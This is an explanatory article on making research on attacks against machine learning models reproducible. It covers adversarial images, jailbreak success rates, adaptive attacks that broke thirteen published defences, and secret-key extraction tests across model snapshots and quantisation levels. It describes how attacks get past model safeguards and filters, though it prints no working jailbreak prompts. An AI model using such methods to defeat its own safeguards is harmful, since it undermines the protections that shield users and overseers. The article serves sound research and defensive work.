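# Reproducible research on attacks against machine learning models: sharing artefacts, fixing model versions and limiting misuse

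## What has to be repeatable in attack research

A machine learning model learns from examples to perform a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or answering a question. An attack on a model is a deliberate attempt to make it fail. The attacker may choose a misleading input, tamper with the training data or alter the model itself. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them. Researchers publish attacks for much the same reason that security researchers publish software flaws, so that someone can fix the weakness and nobody relies on a defence that does not work.

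The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to the photograph, changing each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. An image classifier labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), and people cannot tell the two pictures apart. In symbols, if f is the classifier, x the original image and y its correct label, an adversarial example is an image x′ such that f(x′) ≠ y while the distance ‖x′ − x‖ stays below a chosen limit ε. The limit is a convention of this kind of experiment. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the general definition requires only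 that an attacker designed the input to cause a mistake, so the change can be visible.

The second example is the jailbreaking of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, and often add filters around them. A jailbreak is an input written to make the model produce output that the training or the filters would normally prevent. The panda picture has a correct label and a limit on how far the attacker may change it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that jailbreaks have neither, because "harmful" output has no formal definition and any text may serve as the attack.

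An attack paper therefore has to state its threat model, among other things, before its results mean much. The threat model sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by these properties. A common threat model for images lets the attacker see the whole classifier and change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

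The paper also needs a judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. The main result is then the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases that the judge scores as successes. The ASR is hard to interpret without knowing the judge and the number of attempts per case. Rando and colleagues note that many automated judges count any response other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. A stricter judge could produce a much lower rate from the same responses.

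Finally, the paper has to name the target model, which is the model or deployed system under attack. Anyone can download an open-weight model, keep it and run it. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers and is available only through the provider's interface, so the provider can change or withdraw it. Downloading the weights gives an attacker what Vassilev and colleagues call "model control", while a hosted model usually offers only what they call "query access", the ability to send inputs and read the outputs.

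### Reproduction and replication

The usual definitions of reproducing and replicating a result come from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to some of the computing conference papers it publishes. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a team reproduces a result when it obtains the same result using the original authors' artefacts. It replicates the result when it obtains it using artefacts it developed completely independently.

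Reproducing an attack means running the authors' code against their target and getting the same success rate. Replicating it means building the attack again from its description. A failed reproduction suggests missing files, a changed target or chance. A failed replication is harder to interpret, because the paper may have left out a detail. A successful replication is stronger evidence than a successful reproduction, because a bug in the original code can't carry over to the new code. The first version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* described rerunning author-supplied files as only "a weak form of reproducibility", though a useful first step.

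That phrase sounds odd today because ACM swapped its definitions of "replicated" and "reproduced" in 2020, on the advice of the National Information Standards Organization, to match usage in other sciences. ACM did not change papers that already had badges, so a "replicated" badge from 2019 certifies what a "reproduced" badge certifies now.

Machine learning papers use the terminology of reproducibility even more loosely. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 and found that they used "repeatability", "reproducibility" and "replicability" interchangeably. It sorted what the papers were actually studying into eight topics, from rerunning one's own code to choosing between two models. Its definition of replication is wider than ACM's because it lets another team change the code, the data or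 both, and requires only a result congruent with the original. The wider definition suits attack research, where a team may well keep the published prompts and rewrite only the program that sends them.

### The artefacts of an attack paper

An artefact is anything beyond the paper that a reader needs in order to check it. The current definition in the ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* covers both what the authors made for the study, such as software and input data, and what the experiment generated. A typical attack paper produces the following artefacts.

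| Artefact | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| Full statement of the algorithm | Whether another team can build the attack without the authors' code |
| Code and configuration files | Whether the program does what the paper describes, and which settings gave the reported numbers |
| Adversarial inputs (altered images, jailbreak prompts) | Whether these exact inputs work on the target, and whether they stay within the threat model |
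| Target responses | What the model produced at the time, and how a different judge would score it |
| Judge labels, with the judge's instructions | Whether individual decisions were sound, and whether they add up to the reported ASR |
| Logs | Which model version answered, on what date, after how many attempts, and whether the authors counted the failures |

Papers that propose a defence, or that attack a specially trained model, need to add the trained weights.

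One artefact rarely makes up for the lack of another. Readers need the code to rerun the attack or try it on a new model, and they need the responses and labels to audit the original score by recounting the successes. Shared frameworks such as JailbreakBench exist partly to keep these artefacts together.

### Why a weak attack makes a defence look strong

Attack research needs checking more than most experimental science because its claims concern the worst case. Ordinary accuracy is an average over typical inputs, so a slightly careless measurement gives a slightly wrong average, but an attacker can pick the inputs on which the model does worst. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists testing worst-case robustness as one of three common reasons for evaluating a model against adversarial attacks.

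The average and the worst case can differ greatly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, and it misread 89.4% of their adversarial images. Training on digits with random noise added barely changed the error rate, which was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9%. That figure measures errors under only one quick method of attack, and a better method might have raised it.

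This creates a lopsided burden of proof. One working input shows that a model is vulnerable, and anyone with access to the model can confirm it. To show that a defence holds, a researcher would have to rule out every input that the threat model allows. Mathematical guarantees exist for some defences, but most authors can only run the attacks they have and report the accuracy that remains. That number is an upper bound:

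true worst-case accuracy ≤ lowest accuracy under any attack tried

A bug in the attack, or a search that stops too early, makes the defence look stronger than it is, and the reader sees only the good result. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest that ran every submitted attack against every submitted defence, describes this problem and a similar one for new attacks. It is hard to tell whether a new defence works or just hasn't been tested against the right attack. A new attack may have beaten a defence only because the attack's inventor implemented the defence badly.

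### Thirteen defences re-examined

The clearest historical case is *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues mounted new attacks on thirteen defences from recent papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. All the papers had passed peer review, and almost all had tried an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against the particular defence. In 2017 hardly any defence papers had done that.

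Tramèr and colleagues at least partly broke all thirteen defences with attacks built from techniques already in the literature. The table gives five of the results, all on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The permitted pixel change differs between some rows, so the useful comparison is within each row.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
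|---|---|---|
| Error Correcting Codes | 57% | under 5% |
| k-Winners Take All (adversarially trained version) | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training (generative version) | 55% | 37% |

The first three defences collapsed. Mixup Inference fell to roughly the accuracy of the same model without the defence, 42.5%. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training kept a good part of its accuracy, and running the new attack for longer with more restarts removed only about one more percentage point. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so their success against all of them does not give a failure rate for defences in general. It does show that peer review and adaptive attacks run by a defence's own developers were not enough to reveal these weaknesses.

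The re-evaluation relied heavily on released code. Every defence team had published its source code or supplied it on request, and the Ensemble Diversity team had also released its evaluation code and trained weights. The original attack on Ensemble Diversity had run for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and raising the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%. Repeated runs and a second attack method then completed the attack. The paper reported the ten steps, but finding out how much they had weakened the original attack required the code and the weights.

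In other cases, the code supplied details that the paper had left unclear or omitted. The Mixup Inference paper described its adaptive attack differently in the main text and the appendix, and the source code showed which version the authors had run. The attack code for *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* lacked an operation that the standard algorithm includes. The paper had never defined the algorithm, so a reader could not have known this without the code.

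Missing artefacts limited what Tramèr and colleagues could check. One of the thirteen defences, Temporal Dependency, detects adversarial audio in speech recognition. Its paper reported a low success rate for an attack that could distort the audio without limit, which led the team to suspect a fault in the attack's implementation. They could not confirm this because the attack code had not been released, but they bypassed the defence with their own implementation. They had to leave out one variant of another defence, ME-Net, because no trained model was available and training one would have taken about ten years of processor time.

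ME-Net also shows that a published result can be repeatable and still overstate how robust a defence is. Tramèr and colleagues first reran the original attack on two versions of the defence and measured accuracies of 35% and 50%, in line with the paper. Their improved attack then reduced these to 15% and 32%.

Tramèr and colleagues let others check their re-evaluation. Before publication, they contacted every defence team and offered to share code or adversarial examples. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied, and all of them confirmed the findings. The code for all the attacks is public.

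### Changing targets and usable attacks

That exercise depended on the defended models being fixed files that a second team could run, inspect and attack as often as it liked. Much of the later research targets hosted language models, which providers often update without notice. Rando and colleagues warn that researchers then cannot confirm whether a behaviour persists across versions.

Attack success rates can differ widely between snapshots, the dated versions of a hosted model. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) gave models a secret key and told them to keep it confidential. They then ran 1,000 attempts, spread over the same 16 attacks, against each of several snapshots, and counted an attempt as successful if the key appeared in the response. The success rate was 4.63% for one snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% for another. Readers of a paper that reported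 only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" would not know which rate to expect. Evertz and colleagues also reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. They found that 53 did not identify their models precisely enough throughout, and that none of those 53 discussed the problem.

The other difficulty is that anyone who obtains a working attack can use it. Tramèr and colleagues could release everything with little concern about misuse, since they believed that no deployed system relied on the defences they had broken. Releasing a jailbreak of a chatbot in daily use is riskier. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which describes a system for turning published jailbreak papers into runnable code, acknowledges that easier reproduction may also lower the barrier to misuse. In *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024)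 suggest that conferences ask authors for artefacts to support reproducibility, but accept that it is sometimes right to publish nothing until the flaw has been mitigated.

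## Identifying the exact model that was attacked

A paper that reports an attack on "GPT-4" has not identified the exact model. When Evertz and colleagues ran their tests in July 2025, OpenAI still offered two snapshots of GPT-4 and three of GPT-4 Turbo, and "GPT-4" could mean any of the five. The name also does not indicate whether the researchers used the ChatGPT website or the application programming interface (API). The website may add instructions and moderation that the API does not.

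Open-weight models can also be hard to identify exactly. "Llama 2 7B" is a set of weights from Meta, but people run it from many different files, at different numerical precisions and with different software.

### How much the snapshot can matter

To measure the effect, Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published experiment whose paper gave the model as GPT-4. The method looks for hateful tweets during sudden waves of abuse, such as those around COVID-19 vaccines or Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A language model answers guiding questions about each tweet, then decides whether it is hateful. Evertz and colleagues calibrated the method on the first quarter of each wave, tested it on the second quarter, and ran it with three snapshots.

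| Snapshot | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4-0613` | 82.05% | 87.07% | 88.70% |
| `gpt-4-0125-preview` | 41.03% | 95.52% | 77.16% |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 61.54% | 88.07% | 82.45% |

Recall is the share of hateful tweets that the model flagged, and precision is the share of flagged tweets that were hateful. Evertz and colleagues give only percentages, but the smallest counts that fit all nine are 416 tweets, 156 of them hateful. If those counts are right, `gpt-4-0613` flagged 128 of the hateful tweets and `gpt-4-0125-preview` flagged 64.

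The newer models applied a stricter definition of hate. One tweet insulted an unvaccinated person, and `gpt-4-0613` classified it as identity hate. `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` recognised the insult but classified the tweet only as toxic, because it did not incite violence or hatred.

All three snapshots received the same prompt template, with no individual tuning, and Evertz and colleagues think that better prompting would probably change the results. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a team reruns a fixed program on the wrong snapshot, which is the risk in a reproduction, but not which snapshot is best at finding hate speech. The comparison also slightly favours the argument, because the 11.5-point spread in accuracy is across a family of models rather than within one model that drifted. Elsewhere, the paper lists `gpt-4-0125-preview` under GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 its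 own name.

The secret-key test described earlier, with its 1,000 attempts per snapshot, compares snapshots that share a name.

| Name | Snapshots, oldest first | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | `1106`, `0125` | 4.63%, 16.11% |
| GPT-4 | `0314`, `0613` | 9.56%, 8.05% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | `1106-preview`, `0125-preview`, `2024-04-09` | 1.81%, 2.13%, 2.31% |
| GPT-4o | `2024-05-13`, `2024-08-06`, `2024-11-20` | 1.01%, 0.10%, 0.20% |

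Only GPT-3.5 Turbo changed a lot between snapshots, and its newer snapshot was weaker. The gaps between snapshots of GPT-4 and of GPT-4 Turbo could easily be due to chance. The GPT-4o rates differ by a factor of ten, but that is about ten successes against one or two. So changing the snapshot can change a result greatly or hardly at all, and a reader can't tell which without running both.

Evertz and colleagues call their measured effects "illustrative lower bounds". The effects do seem illustrative, but "lower bounds" is harder to defend, because a prompt tuned for each snapshot might well have narrowed the gaps in the hate-speech test.

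### How often papers leave the model unidentified

Readers could rarely rule out such differences in the 72 papers covered by the review mentioned earlier. Evertz and colleagues searched eight leading security and software engineering conferences for papers whose main contribution depended on a language model. Keyword searches found more than 1,000 candidates, which manual screening reduced to 72. Two researchers from a team of fifteen assessed each paper independently, then met to settle their differences. A group of ten decided the cases they could not resolve.

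The reviewers looked for nine common flaws. The most frequent was "model ambiguity", which means that a paper gives too little detail for anyone to identify the model. The 53 papers already mentioned (73.6%) had this flaw throughout, and another nine (12.5%) had it in some of their results. None of those nine discussed it either. By contrast, 60% of the papers that relied on unchecked labels from a language model acknowledged the risk.

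The 73.6% comes from a strict rule set out in the extended version of the paper by Evertz and colleagues. A paper failed if it omitted the model identifier, the snapshot, the repository commit or the quantisation level, where these applied. Authors who used a hosted model also had to state whether they used the API or the website. A paper could still pass despite an omission if readers could work out the version, for example because only one commit existed at the time. Because a paper with one small omission counts the same as one that gives only a brand name, the 73.6% does not mean that three quarters of the results are impossible to reproduce.

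The reviewers applied the rule fairly consistently. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69 for model ambiguity, compared with an average of 0.55 over the nine flaws. But the sample is broader than attack research, since 38 of the papers studied the security or safety of language models and the others used models for tasks such as finding software bugs. Reporting habits may also have changed since 2024.

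An exact identifier also shows which models a conclusion applies to. In 34 of the 72 papers, reviewers found (in one case, strongly suspected) that researchers had extended their findings to models they had not tested. Evertz and colleagues recommend limiting each claim to the specific models tested, unless those models form a varied and representative set.

### What to record for a hosted model

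The record should start with the snapshot identifier, copied exactly from the code that sent the requests. It should also name the company that served the model, since several companies may sell access to the same model and each may apply different defaults and filters. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, Claude Haiku 4.5 is `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` on Anthropic's own API and `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001` on Google Cloud. Amazon Bedrock uses a third format.

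An endpoint is the address within an API that handles one kind of request. Programs can reach OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through the Responses endpoint or the older Chat Completions, but only Responses lets the model call tools, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). The endpoint can also affect ordinary conversations. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI changed how Responses preserves the model's reasoning when a user edits the start of a conversation, which could affect an attack that rewrites earlier turns. OpenAI also sells several speed tiers and lets customers choose the region that processes a request. Neither option is meant to change the answers, but recording them takes one line.

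Access dates matter because a model can change while its identifier stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images, kept both names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. An image-based attack run on 24 September and repeated on 26 September would have targeted different systems under the same identifier. A single date for the whole paper would hide this difference, so researchers need to log the date of every request.

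The system prompt is the instructions an application's developer places ahead of the user's messages. Authors should publish its full text or state that they used none. In the secret-key test, Evertz and colleagues drew system prompts at random from a pool of about 1,000 so that no single wording would decide the result. A record of that experiment has to include the pool and the method of drawing from it.

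Decoding settings control how the software picks each token (a word fragment) from the candidates that the model has scored. A low temperature favours the highest-scoring candidates, and `top_p` discards the unlikely ones. Methods sections routinely listed both settings until some providers began to remove them. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom value for either, and Google (2026) deprecated both for its Gemini API in July. When a setting cannot be changed, the correct entry is "not adjustable", because a blank looks like an oversight.

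Reasoning settings, which control how much intermediate text a model produces before it answers, have become at least as important. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels for that model, from `low` to `max`. A success rate measured at `low` may not hold at `max`.

Many providers also run filters outside the model. A separate classifier may block a request before it reaches the model or stop the answer partway through. OpenAI monitors some of GPT-6 Astra's agent work and can halt a conversation for review. A halted conversation and a refusal by the model both count as failures for the attacker, but they are evidence about different defences, so the logs should record them separately. Anthropic warns that its safety classifiers, request routing and sampling software can change while the weights behind an identifier stay fixed. It expects any differences to be minor, but a small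 change in a filter could matter a lot to an attack that barely gets past it.

### Fixed names and moving names in late 2026

To pin a hosted model, a researcher has to call it by a name that will keep referring to the same model. A date in the name used to be a good sign that it would. In 2026 the main providers all offer undated names, and the rules for whether these can switch to a different model vary.

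Anthropic stopped putting dates in its identifiers with the Claude 4.6 generation. It promises that each identifier since then stands for one fixed snapshot, and that any updated version will get a new identifier. For earlier models, the undated name is an alias, a pointer that the provider can move. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is therefore an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, even though the two names have the same format. In 2025, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company typically repointed aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot.

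OpenAI lists `gpt-6-astra` as the default snapshot of GPT-6 Astra, with no dated alternative. The company updates some models without renaming them. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a 28 May change to the style and quality of GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API.

Google uses the most cautious wording, saying that its "stable" models "usually don't change". But on 8 October 2026 it began redirecting requests for `gemini-3.7-flash`, a stable model then eight weeks old, to `gemini-3.8-flash`. A script that attacked Gemini 3.7 Flash in September would still have run after that date, but it would have attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash instead.

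| Name in the request | What it leads to |
|---|---|
| `claude-fable-5-2` | One fixed Anthropic snapshot, despite the missing date |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | One fixed Anthropic snapshot |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | The newest dated snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| `gpt-6-astra` | The only snapshot that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra |
| `gpt-5.6` | `gpt-5.6-sol` |
| `chat-latest` | A recent ChatGPT model, which OpenAI changed on 7 October and again on 24 November |
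| `gemini-4-argon` | A stable Google model |
| `gemini-3.7-flash` | `gemini-3.8-flash`, since 8 October |
| `gemini-flash-latest` | Whichever Flash release is newest |

Authors should look up the provider's rule before the experiment starts, because they can't pin a model afterwards. If the API returns the name of the model that answered, they should log it alongside the name they requested. If the product is available only through an alias, as when testing whatever ChatGPT users currently get, authors can state that they could not pin the target and give the dates of the test. Even a pinned snapshot becomes unavailable when the provider retires it.

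### What to record for an open-weight model

Researchers who run a model themselves control everything that a provider would hide. Their record can be complete, but it needs more entries.

Many open-weight models are stored in repositories on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that keeps the past versions of each file. A model's name is not enough to identify the version that was attacked, because developers sometimes replace the weights without changing the name. A commit hash identifies one state of a repository. Evertz and colleagues cite Microsoft's Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, which improved markedly on benchmarks after an update in June 2024. Microsoft kept the name but handled the change well by publishing scores for both versions and documenting the commit.

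A file hash is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different fingerprint. A second team can use the hash to confirm that it has the right weights, wherever it found them. Hashes also help readers correct labelling mistakes. In the extended version of their paper, Evertz and colleagues label two rows of a model table "Llama 2 7b", although one must be CodeLlama, a related model for programming. The rows have different hashes, so a reader can still work out which model is which.

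#### Quantisation

Quantisation means storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Developers commonly release weights as 16-bit numbers. A simple quantisation scheme divides them into small blocks, chooses a scale s for each block and replaces every weight w with an integer q, so that

w ≈ s × q

With b bits, q can take 2^b values, which is 256 at 8 bits, 16 at 4 bits and four at 2 bits. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 3.5 at 4 bits, plus a little for the scales. The rounding slightly alters every calculation in the model and can also change how well the model resists attack.

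Evertz and colleagues repeated the secret-key test on three small open-weight models at several precisions. They took the models from Ollama, a program for running models locally, and TheBloke, a Hugging Face account that distributes quantised copies. The table gives attack success rates for some of these precisions.

| Model and source | Not quantised | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
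| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 18.21% | 14.29% | 15.49% | 40.95% | 69.52% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 19.39% | 63.27% | 58.16% | 70.41% | 67.35% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 6.14% | 5.73% | 4.02% | 8.05% | 1.61% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 11.22% | 6.64% | 29.59% | 17.35% | 13.88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 21.18% | 10.04% | 16.87% | 22.59% | 32.33% |

Evertz and colleagues conclude that models at 2 or 3 bits appear more vulnerable, but nobody could have predicted these rates from the number of bits. CodeLlama fits their conclusion, and Llama 3.1 fits it less neatly. The Ollama copy of Llama 2 does not fit, since it was most resistant at 2 bits. Heavy rounding may have damaged that model so badly that it often failed to produce the key at all, which the test would score as resistance. Llama 3.1 is also odd, because its 8-bit version revealed the key only half as often as the original.

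The bit count is not enough to identify the file. At 8 bits, CodeLlama revealed the key in 14.29% of attempts when it came from Ollama and in 63.27% when it came from TheBloke, though the two unquantised versions had almost the same rate. The paper describes Ollama and TheBloke as "inference engines", while the Evertz and colleagues conference slides call them "providers". The experiment did not separate the effects of the quantisation method, the prompt formatting and the software, any of which could have caused the difference. A record should therefore name the quantisation scheme and the person or tool that applied it.

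#### Chat template, tokenizer and inference engine

A chat template combines the separate messages of a conversation into the single text that a chat model reads, adding markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Developers train a chat model, including its refusals, on a particular template. If the test software applies a different one, the model receives input unlike its training data, and the measured success rate may not hold in normal use. Evertz and colleagues mention incorrect delimiters as one cause of misleading evaluations. Some templates also insert a default system prompt, so authors may send one without realising it.

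The tokenizer splits the text into tokens. The tokenizer and the template usually come from the same repository as the weights, in which case the commit hash covers both. After conversion to another file format, the hash may no longer identify the versions in use. Saving a copy of the template and tokenizer that the software actually used is safest.

The inference engine is the program that loads the weights and computes the response. Its version belongs in the record because a new release may change the default template, decoding settings or context length (the number of tokens the model can take in at once). If a prompt exceeds the context length, the software may cut part of it off without warning, which changes the attack being tested. Inputs were cut short, or probably were, in 24 of the 72 papers in the review, and Evertz and colleagues note that prompt-based attacks often involve long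 inputs.

Open-weight models also run on other companies' servers, and researchers who use one this way need to report it as a hosted model. In another experiment, Evertz and colleagues used the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 through an API. They could report the snapshot but had to list the quantisation as "not disclosed by provider".

### An example record

The following two records are illustrations. `gpt-6-astra` is a real identifier, but the open-weight model and all the dates, counts, file names and hashes are fictional. A real record would give each hash in full. Any other model in the experiment, such as one that writes the attack prompts, needs its own record.

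**Illustration: hosted target**

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier requested | `gpt-6-astra`; no dated snapshot available |
| Identifier returned | `gpt-6-astra` in all 1,200 responses |
| Provider and endpoint | OpenAI API, `v1/responses`, standard tier, global processing |
| Access dates | 5–9 October 2026; time of each request in `logs/` |
| System prompt | Full text in `prompts/system.txt`; the same for every request |
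| Tools | Web search |
| Reasoning effort | `high` |
| Temperature and `top_p` | Not adjustable |
| Output limit | 4,096 tokens |
| Filters outside the model | OpenAI's own, configuration unknown; authors added none. OpenAI stopped 7 conversations, logged separately from refusals |
| Not disclosed by provider | Quantisation; changes to serving software during the test |

**Illustration: open-weight target**

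| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Example-8B-Instruct, no further fine-tuning |
| Repository and commit | Hugging Face, `example-lab/Example-8B-Instruct`, commit `7c41…d09e` |
| Weight file and hash | `example-8b-q4.gguf`, SHA-256 `e83a…51bf` |
| Quantisation | 4-bit, scheme `Q4_K_M`; authors converted the 16-bit weights with the engine below |
| Chat template | Repository version, unchanged; copy in `config/template.txt` |
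| Tokenizer | Same commit as the weights |
| Inference engine | llama.cpp, commit `52fb…a913` |
| Context length | 8,192 tokens; longest input 3,310, so nothing cut off |
| System prompt | None sent; the template inserts none |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.7, `top_p` 0.95, output limit 1,024 tokens, random seeds 1–5 |
| Filters outside the model | None |
| Run dates | 12–13 October 2026 |

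## Keeping a result checkable after the model changes or is withdrawn

A pinned name works only while the provider serves the original model under that name. Anthropic retired `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, one of the fixed snapshots listed in the previous section, on 30 November 2026. Another name on that list, `gemini-4-argon`, will point to a different model from 15 December. A paper that identifies its target exactly may therefore describe an experiment that nobody outside the provider can rerun.

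### How much notice providers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, such as coding models. Previews may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each active model. For Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, that date is 9 November 2027.

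Google sells access to Gemini through Google Cloud and the Gemini API. On Google Cloud, it announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access a month before that date. On the Gemini API, the length of notice before retirement has varied widely. The most recent cases in the table come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

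| Model | Announced | Takes effect | Notice | What happens to old requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days | Fail |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days | Fail |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days | Fail |
| `claude-opus-4-5-20251101` | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days | Fail |
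| `gemini-2.0-flash` | 18 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 103 days | Fail |
| `gemini-2.5-pro` | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days | Go to `gemini-3.8-flash` |
| `gemini-4-argon` | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 days | Go to `gemini-4-carbon` |
| `gemini-3.7-flash` | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | None | Go to `gemini-3.8-flash` |

OpenAI gave three months' notice before withdrawing the GPT-4o snapshot, although its policy promises six for generally available models, and this drew a complaint on the OpenAI Developer Forum. Google wrote on 18 September that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice", then deprecated two of them 45 days later. Leading machine learning conferences take about four months to review a paper, so a provider can withdraw a model while a paper that uses it is still under review.

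Redirecting requests for a withdrawn model to another model is worse for researchers than returning an error, because a team that gets an error at least knows the model is gone. In late 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* still defined a shut-down model as "completely turned off".

A provider can also end access for new users first. From 18 September, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. The team that developed an attack on these models could still have rerun it, but an independent team with a new account could not. OpenAI imposed a similar restriction on `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613` in June 2024.

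Retirement dates also differ between products. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it in the API (OpenAI, 2026). Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models on Bedrock and on Google's managed service, so a model may remain available there after Anthropic has withdrawn it. Moving to another platform can give researchers more time to check a result, but it also changes the serving configuration.

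A provider may keep a model available but remove a feature that the experiment needs. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature, so an old script may fail until someone edits it or switches to an earlier API version. OpenAI is closing self-service fine-tuning in stages, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers will be unable to start new jobs. A team could not then repeat an attack that fine-tunes a model through that service. OpenAI also scheduled its stored prompts and its evaluation platform to shut down on 30 November, which is a good reason not to keep the only copy of an artefact with the provider.

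### Two snapshots from a 2024 benchmark

JailbreakBench, a benchmark for jailbreak attacks published in 2024, named its hosted targets exactly. They were `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106` and `gpt-4-0125-preview`.

On 26 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would retire `gpt-4-0125-preview` and `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106`. It shut down the first on 26 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. It scheduled the second for shutdown on 28 September 2026, and by 18 November that snapshot was no longer on the list of upcoming shutdowns. It has very probably been shut down, but a listed date doesn't prove that. An earlier version of *Deprecations* gives 13 September 2024 as the shutdown date for the older `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613`, yet in April 2025 a user of the OpenAI Developer Forum asked why it was still available.

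The lists also contain mistakes. OpenAI shut down `gpt-4-1106-preview` in March 2026, then announced in April that it would be among the models shut down in October. A developer who replied to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* pointed out the contradiction. The simplest way to check whether a model has been shut down is to send it a request and keep any error message. OpenAI's API can also return a model's shutdown date, which authors can save with their results.

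After a model is withdrawn, a request sent through another company may still appear to work even though a different model handles it. Make, a service for automating office tasks, passed its customers' requests to OpenAI's models. Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* explains that, after the shutdown, GPT-4.1 would handle requests set up for `gpt-4-0125-preview`, and the menu might still show the old name.

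The July 2025 secret-key test by Evertz and colleagues has the same problem. It covered ten OpenAI snapshots. OpenAI's published shutdown dates have passed for eight of them, and the other two are due to shut down on 14 January 2027. JailbreakBench is easier to check because its other two targets, Vicuna and Llama 2, are open-weight.

### Four kinds of change

A hosted target can change in four ways, and each has a different effect on what a rerun measures.

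| Change | What a rerun measures | What becomes of the published ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A new snapshot behind an alias | A different model | It describes only the old snapshot; the new rate may be higher or lower |
| A changed filter around an unchanged model | The same model with different protection | It describes the model with the old filter; a stricter filter normally lowers the new rate |
| A different serving configuration | The same model run with, say, lower precision or another chat template | It may no longer hold, and the direction of the change is hard to predict |
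| Full withdrawal | Nothing, or a replacement model | Outsiders can no longer confirm or refute it by rerunning the attack |

A model alias can switch to a different model within months. Google pointed `gemini-flash-latest` at `gemini-3-flash-preview` on 21 January 2026 and at `gemini-3.5-flash` on 19 May. A team that used the alias in April would have attacked a different model from a team that used it in June.

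A filter can change the result dramatically without any change to the model. Suppose the filter blocks a share b of the attempts and the attack succeeds in a share m of those that get through. Then

ASR = (1 − b) × m

If m is 60% and the filter blocks 10% of attempts, the ASR is 54%. If the provider improves the filter to block 90% and m stays the same, the ASR falls to 6%. The model is as vulnerable as before, and an attacker who found a way around the filter would again succeed in 60% of attempts. In practice m would probably fall too, since a good filter is more likely to block the most harmful exchanges.

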